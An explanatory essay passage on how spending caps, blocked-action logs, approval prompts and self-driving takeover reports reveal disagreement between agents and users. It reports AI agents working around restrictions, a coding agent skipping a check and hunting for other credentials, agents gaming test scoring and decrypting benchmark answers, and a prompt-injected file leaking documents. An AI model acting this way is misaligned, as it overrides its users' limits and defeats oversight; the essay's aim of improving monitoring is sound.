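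### When an agent takes a limit for a fault

The accounting agent kept trying because it hit an error it could not fix. Agents can respond the same way to a deliberate restriction.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents from a supposedly isolated test joined a break-in at another company in July, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) presents such incidents as a new challenge for finance chiefs.

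Users usually want an agent to get around obstacles. Many obstacles are accidental, such as a missing file or a website that is briefly down, and an agent that gave up each time would be useless. A limit the user has set is different because it reflects what she wants. If the agent treats both as faults, it will try equally hard to get past both.

Suppose the runner's payment service refuses a $180 pair of shoes because of its $150 cap. An agent that treats the refusal as a limit on spending will look for a cheaper pair or ask whether she wants to raise the cap. If it treats the refusal as a technical problem, it may look for another way to pay. The cap protects her only if the agent can't spend her money outside that payment service.

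The refusal message could include the reason the payment was blocked. An agent could mistake "payment failed" for a technical fault, but "the user has set a limit of $150; ask her before trying another way to pay" would be hard to mistake for one. The message is only a soft limit, so the cap must still block overspending. The message would also reveal the limit to the agent, which matters if the user wants to learn from the size of refused requests.

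A clear message could also help the runner find the cause of the problem. If the agent had been trying other payment methods and stops when it learns that she set the limit, it had probably misunderstood. If it keeps trying, misalignment becomes much more likely, because a misunderstanding no longer explains its behavior well.

By that standard, the incident METR investigated looks more serious than a misread error message. Learning how a test is scored helps an agent score well, but people run tests to find out what the agent can do. An agent that pursues the score at the expense of that purpose has a different aim from its developers. However, METR could only infer the agents' motives, and with so many agents, the same behaviour might have had several causes.

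People also treat barriers as steps to get through. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, which the window's design made the quickest way to continue. But the trader could not override the hard blocks, and nothing in the regulators' findings suggests an attempt to get around them. An agent may have the time, technical skill and persistence to look for a way around a limit that most people would accept.

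### Failures that nobody reports

These incidents don't show how often agents overspend or escape, because nobody has counted the agents that did similar work without trouble. The cases that become public also tend to be expensive or strange, though a $31 grocery order reached a national newspaper because the customer wrote for the paper.

Caps affect which failures become public. Suppose 2,000 companies use accounting agents, half with a $100 cap and half with no cap, and ten agents in each group get stuck in a loop. The ten without a cap lose $50,000 each, and some of those losses end up in security reports. The ten with a cap lose $100 each, and nobody writes about them. A reader of the reports would see loops only at companies without caps and might conclude that caps prevent loops. In this example, caps reduce the total loss from $500,000 to $1,000 but don't change how often agents get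 stuck.

Investigators also work backwards from one failure. The FCA could be confident that a $4 billion limit would have stopped a $444 billion order. Its findings don't include how many mistaken orders the New York desk's limit had stopped since 2013 or how many legitimate ones it had blocked, and an operator needs both numbers to set a good limit.

If the London desk had had the same limit, the system would have cancelled the whole basket in May 2022. The trader would have corrected the order and tried again, and the public would probably never have heard about it. Citigroup might then have had no reason to fix the pop-up window that let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, or to check whether its monitoring teams would notice an order thousands of times too large.

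## Records: blocked actions, approvals and human takeovers

When a hard limit stops a mistake, often the only trace is a log entry. An operator with thousands of these entries may be able to learn where an agent's judgment differs from its user's, depending on what the log contains.

### What to record

Suppose the runner's agent requests a $180 pair of shoes, the payment service refuses, and the agent buys a $149 pair. A list of completed payments would show only the $149 purchase. The runner also needs a record of the refused request and its amount, since in the office-supplies example the size of a request could reveal a bias better than the refusal did. The record should also include her original instruction, the limit in force at the time, and whether the agent's input included that limit.

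The log should also include what the agent did next, because the refusal looks the same whether the agent stopped, asked her, looked for a cheaper pair, or tried to buy the same shoes with another card.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent whose login failed searched the computer for other credentials. Such failures are ordinary, but the agent's next step showed that it would go around a barrier without asking.

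Anthropic responded by having a second model review potentially harmful actions before they run. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

The number of blocks alone is weak evidence about the agent, because many may be false alarms. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it missed 17%. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions go beyond what the user authorized. The check would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be false alarms.

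Consecutive blocks are better evidence than the total number of blocks. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 blocks by chance. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, unless the agent kept retrying one harmless action that the check kept misjudging. An operator can rule that out by reading what the agent tried each time.

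A record of a blocked action doesn't show why the agent attempted it. Anthropic lists four possible causes: the agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow hostile instructions hidden in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic calls only the last of these "misaligned" and says it does not currently see this in practice. But from the user's point of view, an agent that stayed overeager after repeated corrections would also be misaligned. To find such a pattern, an operator has to link attempts across many tasks.

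### A pendulum that the filter kept upright

Robotics researchers often report how frequently a safety filter intervenes. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to balance a simulated pendulum and to decide how long to hold each command, from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. Longer holds reduce communication. If the filter predicts that the pendulum will lean more than 8.6 degrees, a backup controller takes over for 0.05 seconds.

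The trained controller held its commands for 0.396 seconds on average, and the filter intervened on 0.0% of steps. The researchers trained another version with the hold fixed at 0.40 seconds, so that it could choose only the force, and the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. The pendulum swung more but stayed up, and someone watching only the pendulum might have credited the learned controller with keeping it up.

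Haroon and colleagues conclude that this version amounted to the backup controller, whatever the agent had learned. That is true if we count steps. But the backup's steps lasted 0.05 seconds and the learned controller's lasted 0.40, so the backup was in charge for a smaller share of the time:

*(0.806 × 0.05) / (0.806 × 0.05 + 0.194 × 0.40) ≈ 34%*

Payment logs have the same ambiguity, because a few large blocked requests can be worth more than many small ones. An operator should record both the number of blocked requests and their value.

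Even a rate of 80.6% doesn't show that the controller had the wrong aim. Training deducted 100 points for each intervention, about ten times the largest reward the controller could get on a step. It was therefore trained to avoid interventions, but it couldn't, because a falling pendulum needs faster corrections than a 0.40-second hold allows. The figure also comes from a single training run.

A change in circumstances can also raise the number of interventions. The researchers trained a similar controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it needed almost no interventions. When they made the simulated machine 30% lighter without changing the controller, the filter intervened on 13.9% of steps.

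### Human takeovers of self-driving cars

A test driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car overrides it as the filter would, but uses human judgment instead of a formula. Takeovers might therefore seem a more direct record of disagreement, and for years California required companies to report them.

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a former rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as the end of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. It required companies to report each year the miles they had driven and every disengagement, including its location, its cause, and whether the car or a person had initiated it.

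In the 2018 reports, according to Digital Trends, Apple's cars had a disengagement every 1.1 miles, GM Cruise's every 5,205 and Waymo's every 11,017. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate per mile had halved in a year.

Apple's software was probably not 10,000 times worse than Waymo's. Companies reported their own figures, as The Robot Report pointed out, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that different teams reported different things. Their testing strategies also varied, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. A company that tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to step in only before a likely crash could report far fewer takeovers than one that tests an identical car downtown with a driver who steps in at the first doubt. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Waymo and Cruise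 both criticized the measure, even though it made them look good.

Even the rule's scope was unclear. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text was narrower. Companies could therefore easily have disagreed about what to report.

The California DMV has now dropped these reports, which in its view did not provide "meaningful safety insights". It announced the replacement on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the current rules, companies that test with a driver must report monthly every takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They can't omit a takeover because a simulation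 predicted a harmless outcome. They must also report miles driven, driverless cars that got stuck, and hard braking. These duties apply from 120 days after the rules take effect.

The new figures should be easier to compare, but they seem to leave out some disagreements about judgment. If the system is working normally and the driver takes over because she thinks it has chosen too small a gap in traffic, the takeover probably no longer counts unless somebody classifies the choice as a system failure. This is sensible for a regulator measuring reliability, but someone studying where the car and its driver disagree would need the discarded cases.

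The braking reports may contain some of this missing information. On roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, a company must report any braking that slows the car by 3 metres per second or more, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It must also state what kind of object the system perceived, and one option is "no recognized object". A car that often brakes hard for nothing has a fault that a count of takeovers could miss, because the driver may not have had time to step in.

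### When users approve almost everything

By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests accumulated.

A high approval rate could mean that the agent and its users nearly always agree, or that the users have stopped reading the requests. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 70 of which they would not want if they thought about them. One reads every request and refuses those 70. The other refuses 7% at random without reading any, which lets through about 65 of the 70 unwanted requests. Both have an approval rate of 93%, but only the first user's approvals are strong evidence of agreement, because the second is just as likely to approve an unwanted request as a wanted one.

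An operator could check whether users are paying attention by adding a few harmless test requests that any attentive person would refuse. If a user approves most of them, that user's other approvals deserve little weight.

Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox in which Claude Code can work freely in its project folder but must ask before reaching anything outside it. In internal use, this reduced permission requests by 84%, so a user who would have received 1,000 requests receives 160. If she has ten minutes to review them, she has almost four seconds for each instead of 0.6. A refusal is also more likely to matter for the requests that remain.

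This shows only that users could pay more attention. Anthropic's posts do not compare approval rates, or how well people catch bad requests, before and after the sandbox. With the sandbox, users also no longer have a chance to refuse a poor change the agent makes inside the project folder, so the approval record doesn't show their disagreement.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, until it stops or someone interrupts it.)

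Anthropic attributes the extra interruptions to experienced users who stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. These users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The increase therefore doesn't show that the agent gets worse as people use it.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than disagreement. In the same study, they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7% they already had enough help, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. These shares are approximate because Claude classified the interruptions. A log that recorded only "interrupted" would not distinguish between these reasons.

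Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code may have been doing better work, or the staff may have been paying less attention. Better work is the more likely explanation, because Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, though Claude again judged the success.

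### When blocked attempts fall from 40 to 10

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's shopping agents have a cap of $150 per purchase. In January the payment service blocks 40 attempts per 1,000 tasks, and in June it blocks 10. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What changed | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent improved | It chooses more of what users want | Users review permitted purchases from both months |
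| It learned where the boundary lies | It requests $149 instead of $180 | Both versions face a lower, unannounced limit in simulation |
| Somebody raised the limit | The same requests now pass | The operator applies the old limit to June's requests |
| The tasks changed | Fewer tasks involve expensive goods | Both versions attempt the same set of tasks |

A raised limit is the easiest explanation to test, provided the log includes amounts. If the company raised the cap from $150 to $200 in March, it can check how many of June's requests exceeded $150. If the rate is still 40 per 1,000, the agent's requests haven't become smaller.

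A change in the mix of tasks can alone account for the whole fall in blocked actions. Suppose half of January's tasks were for running shoes, with 8% of those blocked, and the rest were for groceries, with none blocked. The count would be 40 per 1,000 tasks. If only an eighth of June's tasks were for shoes, it would drop to 10, even though the agent treated every task as before. Something similar happened with self-driving test miles in California. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports that they fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. This was probably because Waymo moved more of its driving from testing to commercial service, and companies did not have to report commercial miles.

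An improved agent is harder to tell from one that has learned the boundary, because both make fewer requests above $150. An unannounced limit of $120 helps distinguish them. Suppose January's version makes 100 requests above $120 per 1,000 simulated tasks, of which 40 are above $150. If June's version has only moved 30 of those 40 to $149, it still makes 100 requests above $120. If it has become thriftier, it might make only 25. The company should count only the first request in each task, since a refusal could teach the agent the new limit.

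Once an agent learns its spending limit, the number of blocked attempts is no longer a useful measure of what it would choose without the limit, though learning the limit is not a fault in itself.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a simulation. Anthropic has seen Claude identify the benchmark that was testing it and decrypt the answers, so the company should review real purchases too. Users would see purchases from January and June mixed together, without dates, and mark the ones they would not have made.

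A small random sample may not be enough to detect the change. If 30 purchases per 1,000 have moved from blocked to permitted, and users want none of them, a sample of 200 would contain only about six more unwanted purchases than before. If January's sample had 20, June's would have about 26, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers would learn more by sampling purchases between $120 and $150, the range that would contain the additional unwanted purchases.

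### Reviewing what the limit permitted

Reviewers need details about each approved action, because a harmful one can look normal. In one attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a malicious file contained instructions to upload a user's documents with an attacker's access key. As in Mandiant's GitHub test, the site (here Anthropic's own servers) was on the allowlist, but the account belonged to the attacker. Only a log that identified the account would have revealed the theft. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting any key except the one it had issued for that session.

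Reviewers also need to know exactly what the user agreed to. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its automatic check had let through and found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. A person reviewing the record quickly could make the same mistake.

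Those dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the collection leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Adding a random sample of permitted actions would help fill that gap, though most would be dull to review.

### Penalties for blocked attempts

A company that sees blocked attempts as errors may train its agent to make fewer of them. If training penalizes every blocked payment, an agent that prefers premium brands can switch to $149 shoes, which are within the limit, and keep its preference. The log then contains fewer blocked attempts, and the company loses the requests that might have revealed that preference.

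In the robotics studies, by contrast, penalising interventions seems to have changed the behaviour that caused them. The penalties made Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents less dependent on their filters. Haroon and colleagues' pendulum controller, which also trained with a penalty, needed almost no interventions when it could choose its own timing. If a filter never acts during a run, the controller would have done the same without it.

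The difference is probably how much of the user's aim the limit captures. Engineers want the pendulum to stay upright and the spacecraft to stay below its speed limit, so a controller that learns to respect those bounds has learned much of what they care about. The runner wants good shoes at a sensible price, which her cap only roughly represents. The further a limit is from what the user wants, the more easily an agent can avoid the penalty without serving her.

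This explanation is untested for payment agents, since the evidence on penalties comes from simulated machines. A company that still wants to use penalties could penalize attempts to cross some limits and keep other limits out of training. If attempts to cross the penalized limits fall while attempts to cross the others stay the same, the agent has probably learned the particular limits and not the reason for them.
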